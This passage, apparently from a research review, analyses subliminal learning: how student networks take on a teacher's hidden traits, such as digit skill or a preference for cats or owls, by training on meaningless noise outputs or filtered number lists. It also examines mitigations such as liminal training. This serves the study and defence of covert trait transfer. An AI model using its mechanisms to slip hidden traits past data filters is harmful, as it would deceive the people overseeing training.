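Written out in full, the change in the student's class logits is

−ηε W_C K W_Aᵀ W_A Kᵀ W_Cᵀ g.

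The expression is easiest to follow from right to left. The vector −g is the change in the class logits that would most quickly reduce the teacher's loss. W_Cᵀ converts it into a change in the features on the digit, and Kᵀ gives the side effect of the teacher's step on the features of the noise image. W_A then gives the change in the teacher's auxiliary logits, which the student has to match. The student's step goes from the noise image back to the digit. W_Aᵀ converts the mismatch into a change in the features on the noise image, K gives the side effect on the features of the digit, and W_C gives the resulting change in the class logits.

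Because the teacher and student start with the same K, the matrix that maps auxiliary logits back to class logits is the transpose of the one that maps class logits to auxiliary logits. Their product is therefore MMᵀ, with M = W_C K W_Aᵀ. This matrix is positive semi-definite, which keeps the student's class logits from moving away from the correct answer, as the previous section explained.

In a network with a single hidden layer, each hidden unit has its own weights, so the feature kernel K is zero off the diagonal. A unit's diagonal entry is x·u + 1 if both images activate the unit and zero otherwise, where x·u is the sum of the products of matching pixels. Training on a noise image can therefore teach the student about a digit only through hidden units that both images activate. Although x·u is sometimes negative, K appears twice in the product, so the signs cancel.

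The blog post on superposition uses a different toy model and also supports the need for shared machinery. Its author trained small networks to compress 20 input features into five hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them, and added three, five or ten auxiliary outputs that the teacher's loss ignored. When many features were present at once, the teacher stored only five of them, each in its own dimension, and a student trained on the auxiliary outputs learned almost nothing. When features were rare, the teacher stored more of them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, and the student recovered 30–50% of the strength of the teacher's features. The author, who describes the work as unfinished, concludes that superposition appears necessary. But without superposition the teacher's auxiliary outputs were practically zero, so the experiment can't show whether the student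 failed because superposition was missing or because it had nothing to copy.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* argues that when both networks take many training steps instead of one, a term of the form MMᵀ remains, along with other terms, but this has to be checked by measurement.

### Few auxiliary logits, little information

The rank of W_AᵀW_A, the matrix in the middle of the long product above, is the number of independent directions it can pass on. This is at most the number of auxiliary logits. With three auxiliary logits and 256 features, the features can change in 253 independent directions without changing the auxiliary logits, so the student gets no information about those directions from that image. Brockers and colleagues treat the auxiliary head as a random projection. If it has m outputs and the layer has d features, it preserves about m/d of the variance, or 1.2% for three outputs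 and 256 features. Even one output gives the student a weak signal in the right direction.

A small example shows the kind of error that results. Suppose the teacher's training moves two features from (1, 1) to (3, 1) on some image. The only auxiliary logit equals the first feature plus half of the second, so it rises from 1.5 to 3.5. If the student could adjust its features directly, gradient descent would change them in the proportion 1 to 0.5 and stop at (2.6, 1.8), where the auxiliary logit is also 3.5. A class logit equal to the first feature minus the second would then rise from 0 to 2 in the teacher but only to 0.8 in the student. Adding a second auxiliary logit equal to the second feature would remove this error.

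zroe1, in a forum note that its author calls speculative, describes much the same picture and looked for it in a trained MNIST student. The note counts the principal components, or main independent directions, in the weights of the last hidden layer. The number that stood clearly above the level of an untrained network was roughly the number of auxiliary logits.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* varied the number of auxiliary logits from 1 to 100. Student accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off between five and ten logits, whether the student minimised the squared difference or a divergence between probabilities. Even with almost no bottleneck, students reached only about 83%, compared with about 96% for the teacher. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the drift of the Jacobians during training and to interference between images.

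The more likely explanation for the early plateau seems to be the paper's suggestion that recognising digits depends on only a few directions among the features. The classifier's answer depends only on the differences between its ten class logits, and only nine of those are independent. According to the paper's theory, a large random auxiliary head also passes on all features about equally, because W_AᵀW_A approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. But with 100 features and ten auxiliary logits, W_AᵀW_A has a rank of at most ten, so it is far from a multiple of the identity.

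The limit on rank applies to each noise image separately. Different noise images activate different hidden units, so each has its own K, and the average of MMᵀ over many images can have a much higher rank than the term for any single image. With enough images, one auxiliary logit could in principle move the class logits in every direction that matters.

### More outputs or more noise

Brockers and colleagues tested this. They varied the number of auxiliary outputs from 1 to about 8,200, and the number of noise images in each of the student's five training epochs from 1,000 to about 8.2 million. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. With a single auxiliary output, accuracy rose with the number of noise images until it peaked at 82.9%, then declined. So one meaningless number per image is enough to convey most of the skill of reading digits. (A student that compares softmax probabilities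 could not do this, because the softmax of a single logit is always 1. Brockers and colleagues used the squared difference.)

With 1,000 noise images per epoch, however, adding outputs raised student accuracy only to about 29.1%. Brockers and colleagues interpret each auxiliary output as another random projection of the teacher's features, and each noise image as another point at which those features can be compared. In their view, more of one cannot fully make up for a severe shortage of the other. When they used 500 outputs and a million noise images per epoch, and also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head, students averaged 96.82% and teachers 96.86%, although the students' hidden layers did not share their teachers' starting weights.

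The 29% figure may reflect short training as much as limited information. Brockers and colleagues define the number of noise images per epoch as the batch size times the number of gradient steps. Their usual batch was 1,000 images. If they kept that size, students with 1,000 images per epoch took one step per epoch, or five in total. At their learning rate of 0.001, the Adam optimizer typically changes a weight by no more than about 0.001 in each of its first steps, so these students could move a weight by only about 0.005. Starting weights in the second hidden layer were as large as 0.06. Perhaps 1,000 images contain enough information to train a better student, and these students stopped too early. Training on a small, fixed set of noise images for thousands of steps would show whether they did.

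Counting equations is another way to think about the amount of data. Zhang and Chen trained students on a fixed set of 102,400 noise images with six auxiliary logits, which gives 614,400 numbers to match, each supplying one equation. Their standard network had about 102,500 weights, so there were about six equations per weight, and its students came close to their teachers' accuracy. Using the measure described in the previous section, Zhang and Chen also calculated that nearly all of the relevant part of the teacher's shift could be reconstructed from the auxiliary outputs, far more than in the narrow networks of the trouser–sandal experiment.

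The number of equations is only a rough guide, since many of them can be nearly redundant. Kitkana and Arora's student models had fewer equations than weights and still averaged 55% accuracy. They started from the teacher's initial weights, so they only had to reconstruct how training had changed those weights.

*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports a sharper dependence on data than this. Students trained on a teacher's output probabilities for part of a dataset the teacher had memorised could often answer correctly on the part they had never seen. In networks of the same general kind as the digit classifiers, a student with too little data fitted the probabilities without matching the teacher on other inputs. When the student had enough data to identify the teacher, it matched the teacher on those inputs too, and its accuracy on the unseen part jumped.

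### Is noise better than pictures?

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* found that students with 20 auxiliary logits did best when trained on random noise, whether the pixels came from a uniform or a normal distribution. Real MNIST images gave less transfer, even though the students were tested on digits. Shuffled-pixel digits and a constant grey image did worse still or failed.

The paper describes noise as a broadband probe because random pixels vary in every direction and so exercise all parts of the network's body. Pictures of digits occupy a small region of the space of possible images. The paper adds that K is close to zero between structured inputs and the test digits, which would block transfer.

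I doubt this last step, at least for the one-hidden-layer network in the experiment, where the entries of K depend on x·u. Two digit images tend to have bright strokes in the same central area, so x·u is usually large. Positive and negative products mostly cancel between a digit and a noise image whose average pixel value is zero. K should therefore be larger between two digits than between a digit and noise. A more likely explanation is that digit images vary a lot in a few ways and very little in most others, so the student's steps exaggerate a few components of the teacher's change and underweight the rest. Chen and colleagues found this kind of distortion in language models. Noise varies equally across all pixels, so it should cause less of it.

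Which images work best depends on the student's architecture, because the images have to activate the parts of the network that the task uses. Brockers and colleagues also trained convolutional students, which detect small local patterns such as edges. These students did better with Perlin noise, a cloud-like texture in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, than with independent random pixels, which do not reliably activate such detectors.

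*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* also tested for the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a teacher prompted to love cats. Students named cats in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after training on replies to strings of random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions. Before this training, the model named cats in 3.2% of answers. The order fits the broadband idea, but the three datasets differ in other ways. The medical answers came from a pool of only 30 questions. The teacher's prompt also included an instruction to fill its answers with love for cats, and the filter for the two English datasets removed only replies containing "cat" or "cats". Mentions of kittens or purring could have stayed in, and they would fit more easily into a reply to random words than into an answer about pneumonia.

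### What a language model lacks

A language model uses the same output layer to produce the logits for "7", "cat" and every other token, so it has no separate auxiliary head. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the analogy might still hold if the tokens in the training data correspond to the auxiliary head and the tokens that express the trait correspond to the class head. They expect the two sets to act as roughly independent readouts of the model's activations, but they have not tested this. If the sets overlap, the trait could also transfer more directly than through the body, because training could change output weights that the trait itself uses.

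*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* argues that language models do not have this bottleneck. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the last hidden layer usually has a few thousand activations, so the outputs could reflect any change in those activations. The paper tests how much of this capacity the trait needs by using Qwen students trained to match only some of the teacher's 3,584 final activations. Matching 500 of them gave a cat rate of about 88%, close to the teacher's 90.1%. Matching two to five gave 50–63%, and matching one gave only about 6%. The preference therefore shows up in almost any small sample of the activations.

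But these students matched exact activation values, whereas the student in the number experiment learned only from sampled tokens. The full set of logits could convey far more than one sampled token does, though the size of the vocabulary limits how much.

The closest language-model counterpart to the digit experiment is probably the random-network task of Dubiński and colleagues, because it also requires the student to learn a skill that its starting model lacks. The best linear formula explains 27% of the variance in the random network's outputs. The student trained to match the teacher's probabilities did better than that, so it had also learned something about the network's nonlinear part. The student trained on sampled words did slightly worse than it would have by always giving the average answer. Sampled text did improve letter counting, but the starting model already had some of that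 skill.

The digit classifiers also start from random weights, and the teacher's entire change comes from learning digits. A language model that develops a preference for owls already had a concept of owls and some tendency to name them, so its student has much less to learn.

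## Does the pull last over many training steps?

The student in the digit experiment takes about 300 gradient steps, and the theorem covers only the first. At that step the student still has the teacher's starting weights, so both networks have the same Jacobian J. The student computes every later gradient at new weights, where some hidden units have switched on or off and J is different. By step 200, the algebra of the first step can no longer be used to predict which way the student moves.

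If J stayed constant, each small step would leave the student at least as close to the teacher's weights as before, no matter how many steps it took. The student's total movement δ would always satisfy Δ·δ ≥ ½|δ|², where Δ is the teacher's shift, so the two could never point in opposite directions. In a real network J changes, so whether the pull lasts has to be measured. Zhang and Chen point out that when J changes, a student can match the teacher's outputs while accumulating changes at right angles to the behaviour of interest.

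### Two gradients at every step

At each step, Kitkana and Arora computed the gradients of two losses at the student's current weights. One was the imitation loss on the current batch of noise images, and the other was the ordinary digit loss on 10,000 labelled digits. The student trained only on the imitation loss. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small enough training step on the noise images also reduces the digit loss.

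Across 100 runs, the inner product was positive on 78.1% of steps on average. The mean cosine of 0.0075 corresponds to an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Alignment was highest early in training, when the digit loss was falling fastest.

Such a weak alignment can be enough because the rest of the step hardly matters to the digit loss. To first order, movement at right angles to the digit gradient leaves that loss unchanged, so it doesn't cancel the small useful part. Suppose all 300 steps had the same length. With an average cosine of 0.0075, their useful parts would add up to 2.25 step lengths. If the cosines followed a normal distribution with 78.1% of them positive, their standard deviation would be about 0.0097, and independent fluctuations over 300 steps would come to only 0.17 step lengths. The steady part would be about 13 times as large as the noise, even though more than one step in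 five went the wrong way. (This is only a rough guide, because the digit gradient turns during training and the steps vary in length.)

Some positive alignment is unsurprising, since the students learned to read digits. A loss can hardly fall over hundreds of small steps without positive alignment, unless the curvature of the loss causes the fall. The group's next experiment tested whether curvature was the cause.

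### Removing the aligned part

Call the imitation gradient g and the digit gradient t. Whenever g·t was positive, Kitkana and Arora replaced g with

g̃ = g − (g·t / |t|²) t.

The subtracted term is the part of g that lies along t, so g̃·t = 0. For example, if g were (3, 4) and t were (1, 0), g̃ would be (0, 4). When g·t was zero or negative, they left g unchanged.

Average accuracy on test digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, which is what guessing would give. The imitation loss fell along almost the same curve as before. With plain gradient descent, a small step along g̃ reduces the imitation loss by sin²φ times as much as a step along g, where φ is the angle between g and t. For a cosine of 0.0075, sin²φ is 0.99994, so the two steps reduce the loss by almost the same amount.

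The result is good evidence that digit skill reaches the student through the small aligned component and not through curvature. However, the projection removed this component only when it was helpful, and the digit loss rose markedly instead of staying level. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the harmful components that remained. Removing the component regardless of its sign would be a fairer test. The students also trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient after the projection, so their actual steps were not exactly at right angles to t.

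### A theory for later steps

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* extends its kernel argument to explain why the alignment is weak but persistent. A teacher that trains for many steps has a shift made up of many gradients. The paper substitutes this sum into the student's update at a later step and splits the effect on the class logits for one digit into three terms:

- Teacher steps on that same digit contribute a term of the form MMᵀ, with M computed at the student's current weights. This term cannot push the logits away from the correct answer.
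- The same teacher steps also contribute a drift term, because the Jacobians have changed between the teacher's step and the student's.
- Teacher steps on all other images contribute a cross-sample term.

The paper treats the drift and cross-sample terms as zero-mean noise. They can outweigh the MMᵀ term at any single step but cancel over many steps, while the MMᵀ term accumulates.

The cross-sample term is assumed to have zero mean, which can't be right for the test images used to measure accuracy. The teacher never trained on these images, so their MMᵀ and drift terms are both zero, and all of the student's skill on them has to come through the cross-sample term. This is plausible, because the teacher's training steps on other 7s change hidden units that a new 7 also activates. The formula also leaves out the distance the student has already covered, so it doesn't show the pull weakening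 as the student gets closer to the teacher.

The paper's measurements are more convincing than this derivation. Over 1,500 steps, the change in the student's class logits had a component in the direction that reduces the digit loss, and this component was noisy but persistently positive. With different starting weights, it stayed near zero.

### When the teacher moves too far

Zhang and Chen found that student accuracy rises and then falls as the teacher's shift grows, which is also relevant to long training. They note that the linear approximation breaks down, and that after a very large shift, many different weight changes could produce similar outputs, so a student can match the teacher without making the same weight changes.

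In a model whose output is the product of its two weights, the student recovers a smaller share of the teacher's weight change as that change grows. The teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and the teacher's training changes only the first weight. If the teacher ends at (1.1, 1), a student trained in small gradient steps to match its output ends near (1.05, 1.05), recovering 49% of the shift in the first weight. If the teacher ends at (4, 1), the student ends at (2, 2) and recovers 33%. If the teacher ends at (9, 1), the student recovers 25%. In each case the student matches the teacher's output exactly, but its second weight also changes, while the teacher's stays at 1.

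The student's absolute gain still grows in this example, so the example doesn't reproduce the fall in accuracy. Limited training might account for part of that fall. Zhang and Chen trained every ordinary student network for the same 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. With Adam, this lets a weight move by roughly 0.6 at most, so students may not have been able to reach the most distant teachers. Longer student runs would show whether limited training contributed to the fall.

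### Holding the student back early

If the pull is strongest at the start, restraining the student early might prevent it from acquiring the trait. The 2025 paper *Liminal Training* reported that small Qwen models acquired a trait in a spike within the first 10 to 20 steps. It proposed liminal training, which adds a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's output probabilities and those of the original model. The penalty has full weight for the first pass over the data, then declines steadily to zero by the end of training.

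Kitkana and Arora tried this on the digit classifier, and the students still reached 48.97%. The penalty reduced the alignment during the first pass, but the digit loss kept falling and fell faster as the penalty faded.

This is roughly what the linear approximation predicts. The imitation loss pulls the auxiliary logits toward the teacher's, and the penalty pulls them back toward their starting values with about equal strength, so the combined loss is lowest about halfway between. In effect, the student first imitates a teacher that has shifted half as far in the same direction, then imitates the full teacher as the penalty disappears. The student therefore still acquires the trait, but later.

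The result was different in language models. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points after ordinary training on number lists, compared with 0.2 after liminal training. Qwen2.5-7B showed the largest effect, with a rise of 9.1 points after ordinary training and 0.1 after liminal training.

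These figures are averages over checkpoints throughout training, so a delay alone would also have lowered them. Another of the group's experiments suggests that the effect is more than a delay. They trained a student on mathematical solutions written in French and measured how often it answered English questions in French. The average over training was 74.6% without a penalty and 7.3% with a penalty during only the first of three passes. If the French habit had fully returned once the penalty ended, the average would have been about 50%. A penalty during only the last pass gave 39.1%. The French is visible in the training data, so this trait was not subliminal, but the experiment shows that an early penalty can have a lasting effect in a language model. Yanagisawa and colleagues have not identified the mechanism.

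Keeping a student close to its starting point does not always weaken transfer, either. Feng and colleagues penalised the size of the weight changes instead of the change in outputs. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never answered "cat" without the penalty, but did so 78% of the time with it. A small change in the weights can evidently carry the whole preference, so limiting how far they move is not enough to block it.

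### Lottery tickets and low-loss paths

An informal conjecture from an online forum gives another reason why a student might stay close to a teacher that shares its starting weights. It draws on the lottery-ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a sparse subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can be trained alone from its original weights to the accuracy of the full network. According to the conjecture, teacher and student have the same ticket because they start from the same weights. The teacher would store its trait in those few weights, and imitation would keep changing the same weights in the student.

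The conjecture also relies on linear mode connectivity. When two networks share their starting weights or an early stretch of training, the loss often stays low along the straight line between their final weights. The student could then move toward the teacher without passing through a region of high loss. But low loss along the line doesn't explain why the student would move that way, so the conjecture still needs something like the gradient alignment described above.

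The person who proposed this idea suggested several tests. One is to replace part of the student's starting weights with new random values and see whether transfer falls in proportion to the share of the ticket destroyed. Another is to copy only the ticket into a fresh network and see whether transfer returns. Both tests would need a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen weights, since any shared weights might help.

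The existing evidence only partly supports the conjecture. Tang and colleagues counted how often students outscored every control. Among Pythia models, this happened in 47% of runs with the same starting weights and a different order of training data, but in 16% with different starting weights and the same order. Among OLMo models, it happened in 37% of runs with the same starting weights and different training text, and in 48% with different starting weights and the same text. Feng and colleagues found that much of a student's preference lies in very few directions in each weight matrix. For one rank-8 student, keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix lowered the cat rate only from 62% to 55%. A single direction usually involves all of a matrix's entries, so the preference looks more like a simple change spread over many weights than a sparse ticket.

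### From digits to language models

The digit experiments show that a weak first-order pull can last for hundreds of steps and produce a large effect. The evidence from language models is less direct. Blank and colleagues compared gradients from a cat-loving teacher's number lists with gradients from neutral lists. The difference had a small, consistent component along the direction in which the cat instruction shifts the model's activations, but they measured this only in the original model, before training the student. During the first 1,000 steps of training, the student's accumulated change in activations became steadily more aligned with the instruction's effect, while the control's alignment stayed around 0.1. A lasting pull would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show the sign of the gradient alignment at each step.

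Feng and colleagues trained students for much longer, making 40 passes over 10,000 lists in about 6,000 steps. The pull evidently lasts, because the students' preference for cats kept rising slowly even after they had memorised the lists and stopped improving on new ones, which happened within a few passes. But repeating the same data was less effective than using new data. At the higher ranks, the preference stayed well below the level that students reached after two passes over 25,800 different lists, which took only about 780 steps.

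A steady pull could produce the sudden spike in *Liminal Training*. If each step raised the logit for "owl" by 0.5 relative to all the alternatives, its probability would go from 1% to 7% in four steps and to 60% in ten. Reversals are harder to explain. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw some traits rise sharply and then fall back, and animal probabilities also fluctuated during training on neutral data, especially for animals the model already favoured. In language models, other effects of fine-tuning are evidently large enough to mask or undo a weak pull for a time.

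The complexity of the trait may explain some of the remaining differences. When Feng and colleagues trained digit students with LoRA, accuracy rose with rank until about rank 16, whereas animal preferences transfer best at rank 1. When they restricted the teacher's change to rank 1, digit students did equally well at all low ranks, worse at high ranks, and worst with full fine-tuning, much as in the language models. A digit classifier may therefore be a better model of preference transfer when its teacher has learned something as simple as a preference.

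A direct test would be to repeat the projection experiment in a language model. At each training step on the number lists, the experimenter would remove the part of the gradient that makes "cat" a more likely answer to questions about animals. If the student learned the lists as well as before but no longer came to prefer cats, the explanation from the digit classifier would also apply to the language model.

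## What must teacher and student have in common?

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, but researchers disagree about whether this is necessary for transfer. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* calls shared initialization a "strict prerequisite" because its students reached only 9.52% accuracy on digits, about the same as guessing, when the teacher had started from different weights. However, Brockers and colleagues found transfer between models with different hidden layers, as long as the output heads matched.

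These results are compatible, because the different start in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* changed the heads as well as the hidden layer.

### Changing one part at a time

Brockers and colleagues gave each student a copy of the teacher's starting weights, then replaced one part of the copy with new random values before training. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds and with different numbers of auxiliary outputs.

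Replacing either or both hidden layers made students less accurate, but enough auxiliary outputs restored transfer. Replacing the auxiliary head strongly suppressed transfer. Replacing the class head left students at chance accuracy, no matter how many auxiliary outputs they had.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, ran similar tests with five seeds on a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and three auxiliary logits. Students that shared all the teacher's starting weights averaged 64.3% accuracy. Replacing the auxiliary head lowered this to 38.0%, and replacing both heads lowered it to 9.3%. Students with a new auxiliary head did fairly well, perhaps because they had so few auxiliary logits. Brockers and colleagues also found that accuracy with a random auxiliary head was higher with very few outputs and fell as they added more, which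 their theory does not explain.

| Experiment | Starting weights shared with the teacher | Auxiliary outputs | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* | All | 20 | 75.2% |
| *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* | None | 20 | 9.5% |
| Chauhan and Shah | All | 3 | 64.3% |
| Chauhan and Shah | All except the auxiliary head | 3 | 38.0% |
| Chauhan and Shah | Hidden layers only | 3 | 9.3% |
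| Brockers and colleagues, best case | Both heads only | 500 | 96.8% |

Both explanations predict failure when the teacher and student share nothing, so the 9.52% result doesn't distinguish between them. Testing a student with the teacher's heads but a different hidden layer would, but *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* did not include this test. The paper's network would suit it well because it has 20 auxiliary outputs for only 100 features.

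The heads are part of the starting weights, so even Brockers and colleagues' best-case students share some random numbers with their teachers. In these classifiers, teacher and student seem to need the same initial class head but not the same initial hidden layers.

### Recovering the features and reading them out

Brockers and colleagues explain their results with two conditions. The student has to recover at least some of the teacher's features, and its class head has to map those features to classes the same way the teacher's does.

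They prove that the second condition fails on average if the student's class head is random. Standard methods draw every weight in the head independently from the same distribution, so any reordering of the ten digit outputs is as likely as any other. Each output is therefore equally likely to be in the correct digit's place, so average accuracy is exactly 10%, even if the student has copied the teacher's features perfectly.

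A single student can still score above chance by luck. Suppose the features separate the digits perfectly and the random head only shuffles the ten labels. Each label left in its proper place adds about 10 points of accuracy. About 26% of shuffles leave at least two labels in place, so about a quarter of such students would score 20% or more without a compatible class head. This is a good reason to average over many seeds.

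The auxiliary head matters for the first condition, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the teacher's features for an image are (3, 1), and its two auxiliary outputs equal the first and second features, in that order. A student with the same auxiliary head can match these outputs only if its own features are (3, 1), however its hidden layers were initialized. If the student's auxiliary head instead outputs the features in the opposite order, the student matches the teacher's outputs with features (1, 3). Its imitation loss is zero, but a class head that relies on a large first feature will give the wrong answer.

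In the best-case experiment, 500 auxiliary outputs measured 256 features. A student that matched every output exactly would have to match every feature, so it makes sense that its hidden layers could start from any weights. When there are fewer outputs than features, Brockers and colleagues estimate that the class signal weakens to roughly the ratio of outputs to features, or 4% with 10 outputs and 20% with 50. In directions the auxiliary head does not measure, the student's random weights still determine its feature values, which act as noise.

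More noise images can't supply the missing directions, because the same head measures every image. This is probably why students with new hidden layers need many auxiliary outputs. The students that reached 82.9% with a single output started with the same weights as the teacher, so imitation also pulled their hidden layers toward the teacher's.

When the student's hidden layers match the teacher's but its auxiliary head is random, training can partly correct the head. The student's features still resemble the teacher's, so the head that best predicts the teacher's auxiliary outputs from them is close to the teacher's own head. Gradient descent moves the student's head toward it, but the hidden layers receive misleading gradients while the head is still wrong. If the hidden layers are random too, the student's features don't resemble the teacher's, and the theory predicts that the student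 won't take on the teacher's traits.

Brockers and colleagues conclude that a student needs either starting weights similar to the teacher's or the same auxiliary head to recover anything, and needs both to perform well. In their best case, however, students with random hidden layers matched their teachers, which contradicts the claim that performing well requires both.

Chauhan and Shah provide separate evidence that a signal in the outputs is not enough for a student to learn from. They averaged the original teacher's auxiliary logits with those of teachers that had started from other weights. Student accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five. The averaged logits still contained about 1.84 bits of information about which digit an image showed, the same as one teacher's logits, but the student couldn't use most of it.

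### How much mismatch is too much?

The limit that Brockers and colleagues derived for a noisy auxiliary head applies to the average cosine between the student's and the teacher's weight changes early in training. In full, it is

cos ≤ cos₀/√(1 + r²), where r = √d·δ/√β.

Here d is the number of features, cos₀ is the cosine without noise, δ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, and β is the squared length of the weight vector for one auxiliary output. In a wide layer, the added noise is nearly perpendicular to the original weight vector. The student's correction to its features therefore gains a perpendicular part r times as long as the useful part. By Pythagoras' theorem, this makes the whole correction √(1 + r²) times as long as the useful part, so the cosine is divided by √(1 + r²).

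Their network has d = 256 features and starting weights uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d, so β = 1/3. Noise of δ = 0.02 gives r = 16 × 0.02/0.577 = 0.55, which leaves at most 87% of the original alignment. Noise of δ = 0.06 gives r = 1.66 and leaves at most 52%. The theory assumes small noise, so it is less reliable in the second case, where δ is close to the largest starting weight, 0.0625.

The limit does not depend on the number of auxiliary outputs, as long as that number is much smaller than d, so adding more outputs with the same distortion should not fix the direction. When the group froze a noisy auxiliary head, using more outputs or more noise images helped only to a limited extent.

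The derivation leaves out another effect of the noise. Because the heads differ, the starting outputs of teacher and student no longer cancel, which adds a term to the gradient. Brockers and colleagues expect this term to average out over many images, but suspect it explains why the second hidden layer loses alignment faster than the limit predicts. The term may not average out, because the hidden units' outputs are never negative and so their average is not zero.

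Chauhan and Shah moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's across the whole network in 16 steps, then measured student accuracy and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for the similarity of two networks' activations. Accuracy and CKA fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. They conclude that similar internal representations are what allow transfer.

But this procedure changed the heads along with the hidden layers, so it can't show which change mattered. CKA also ignores rotations and reorderings of the features. In the example above, it would rate the swapped features (1, 3) as identical to (3, 1), although the class head produces the wrong output from them.

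Another experiment in the same paper shows that CKA isn't the whole explanation. Raising the teacher's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut student accuracy from 56.8% to 10.4%, although the teachers were still 94.8% accurate and CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. In the first experiment, students with a CKA of 0.89 still learned a good deal, since accuracy had fallen only halfway at a CKA of about 0.85. One possible reason for the difference is that a high learning rate changes the teacher's class head, while the student keeps the original. Freezing the teacher's class head would test this.

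### Different architectures

If only the heads have to match, the rest of the student can have a different design. Brockers and colleagues found transfer to students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and to a convolutional network with about the same number of weights. Each student's last hidden layer had 256 features, like the teacher's, so that the teacher's heads would fit.

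Students also did best when their first hidden layer was roughly as wide as the teacher's. The group tested widths from 8 to 4,096 units. Narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's features. Very wide ones had a much higher imitation loss on new noise images, which the group attributes to overfitting. Overfitting seems unlikely, because every training batch consisted of new images and the students had nothing to memorise. The learning rate may have been too high for such wide layers.

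Harder tasks also reduced transfer. With 50 auxiliary outputs, student accuracy fell much faster than teacher accuracy as the number of classes of handwritten characters grew from 2 to 47.

### When identical starts fail

Even identical starting weights do not guarantee a large effect. Brockers and colleagues varied the number of features in the last hidden layer while giving teacher and student the same architecture and starting weights. As the layer widened, student accuracy rose at first, then collapsed at very large widths, although the teachers remained accurate. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only one small training step.

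In the wide networks, the teacher's class head moved away from the copy the student kept during training, and the student's auxiliary head moved away from the teacher's. Freezing only the class head did not prevent the collapse. Freezing the auxiliary head made it much milder, but some decline remained even with both heads frozen.

The group blames noise in the gradient. For each auxiliary output, one direction in the d-dimensional feature space corrects the student's head, and the other d − 1 directions add only noise. With N images, the useful part of the gradient grows in proportion to N and the noise in proportion to √(dN), so the ratio of noise to useful gradient is proportional to √(d/N). For a batch of 1,000 images, √(d/N) is 0.5 with 256 features and 3.2 with 10,000.

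The optimizer may be just as important. The largest starting weight in the heads is 1/√d, where d is the number of features, so it is 0.0625 with 256 features but only 0.01 with 10,000. Adam's steps don't shrink to match. At the group's usual learning rate of 0.001, ten steps in the same direction could move a weight in the wider network by 0.01, as much as its largest possible starting value. Lowering the learning rate as the layer gets wider would show how much of the collapse is due to these relatively larger steps.

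This kind of drift is less of a concern in most language-model experiments. Language models have thousands of features, but LoRA usually leaves the output layer frozen.

### Do language models need a shared start?

For language models, "shared initialization" usually means that the teacher and student start from the same pretrained model, whereas the digit networks start from the same random weights. Two models can also have the same random weights before pretraining and then diverge because they are trained on different data.

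Brockers and colleagues extend their analogy between output heads and groups of tokens to predict that traits can pass between language models with different hidden layers if their vocabulary layers are compatible. They cite earlier evidence that Llama 3 models of different sizes arrange their output tokens in similar ways, so one teacher might influence a whole family of student models.

Tang and colleagues have since tested part of the prediction with number lists. They found transfer between Pythia models with different random starts, between Pythia models of different sizes, and in both directions between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures but similar tokenizers. (They also discovered that some published Pythia models, supposedly with different starting weights, actually shared them, so they trained two replacements.)

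The effects between different models were mostly small. Among Pythia students that outscored every control, the median gain in the probability of the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model. It was 6.0 points when they shared only their random starting weights, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the data differed. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 of 5,520 students outscored every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. By chance, more than 229 students would outscore every control only 5% of the time.

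An experiment with only a few students could easily miss effects this small. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5% against its control's 9.3%. They also tested a skill, which may be harder to transfer than a preference.

Tang and colleagues found that sharing only the initial random weights increased transfer among Pythia models, but did not detectably increase it among OLMo models trained on different text. Sharing the pretrained weights had a much larger effect in both families.

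Transfer between different models seems stronger when the student matches the teacher's probabilities for all tokens. Trained this way, students picked up a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But when the student matched only the teacher's top tokens, with animal names left out, almost no transfer remained from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

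None of these experiments isolates the vocabulary layer, so the prediction about compatible heads remains untested. The analogy is also imperfect because a digit student's class head is random and means nothing without the teacher's features, while any pretrained language model can already output "cat" from its own features. The harder requirement is probably that training on the same numbers affects the features for cats similarly in both models. To test the role of the vocabulary layer, researchers could pretrain pairs of models with the same frozen vocabulary layer but different hidden layers, then compare them with pairs that differ in both.

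Hadley and Gultepe attribute the signal to meaningless connections, which teacher and student would share only if they started from the same weights. To test for these connections, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

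This supports a role for arbitrary connections, but the noise might also have made the models easier to change by fine-tuning. Giving teacher and student different noise would distinguish between the two explanations. Tang and colleagues' results show that teacher and student don't strictly need a shared starting point, but transfer between different models is weak, which suggests that most of the signal is specific to one model.

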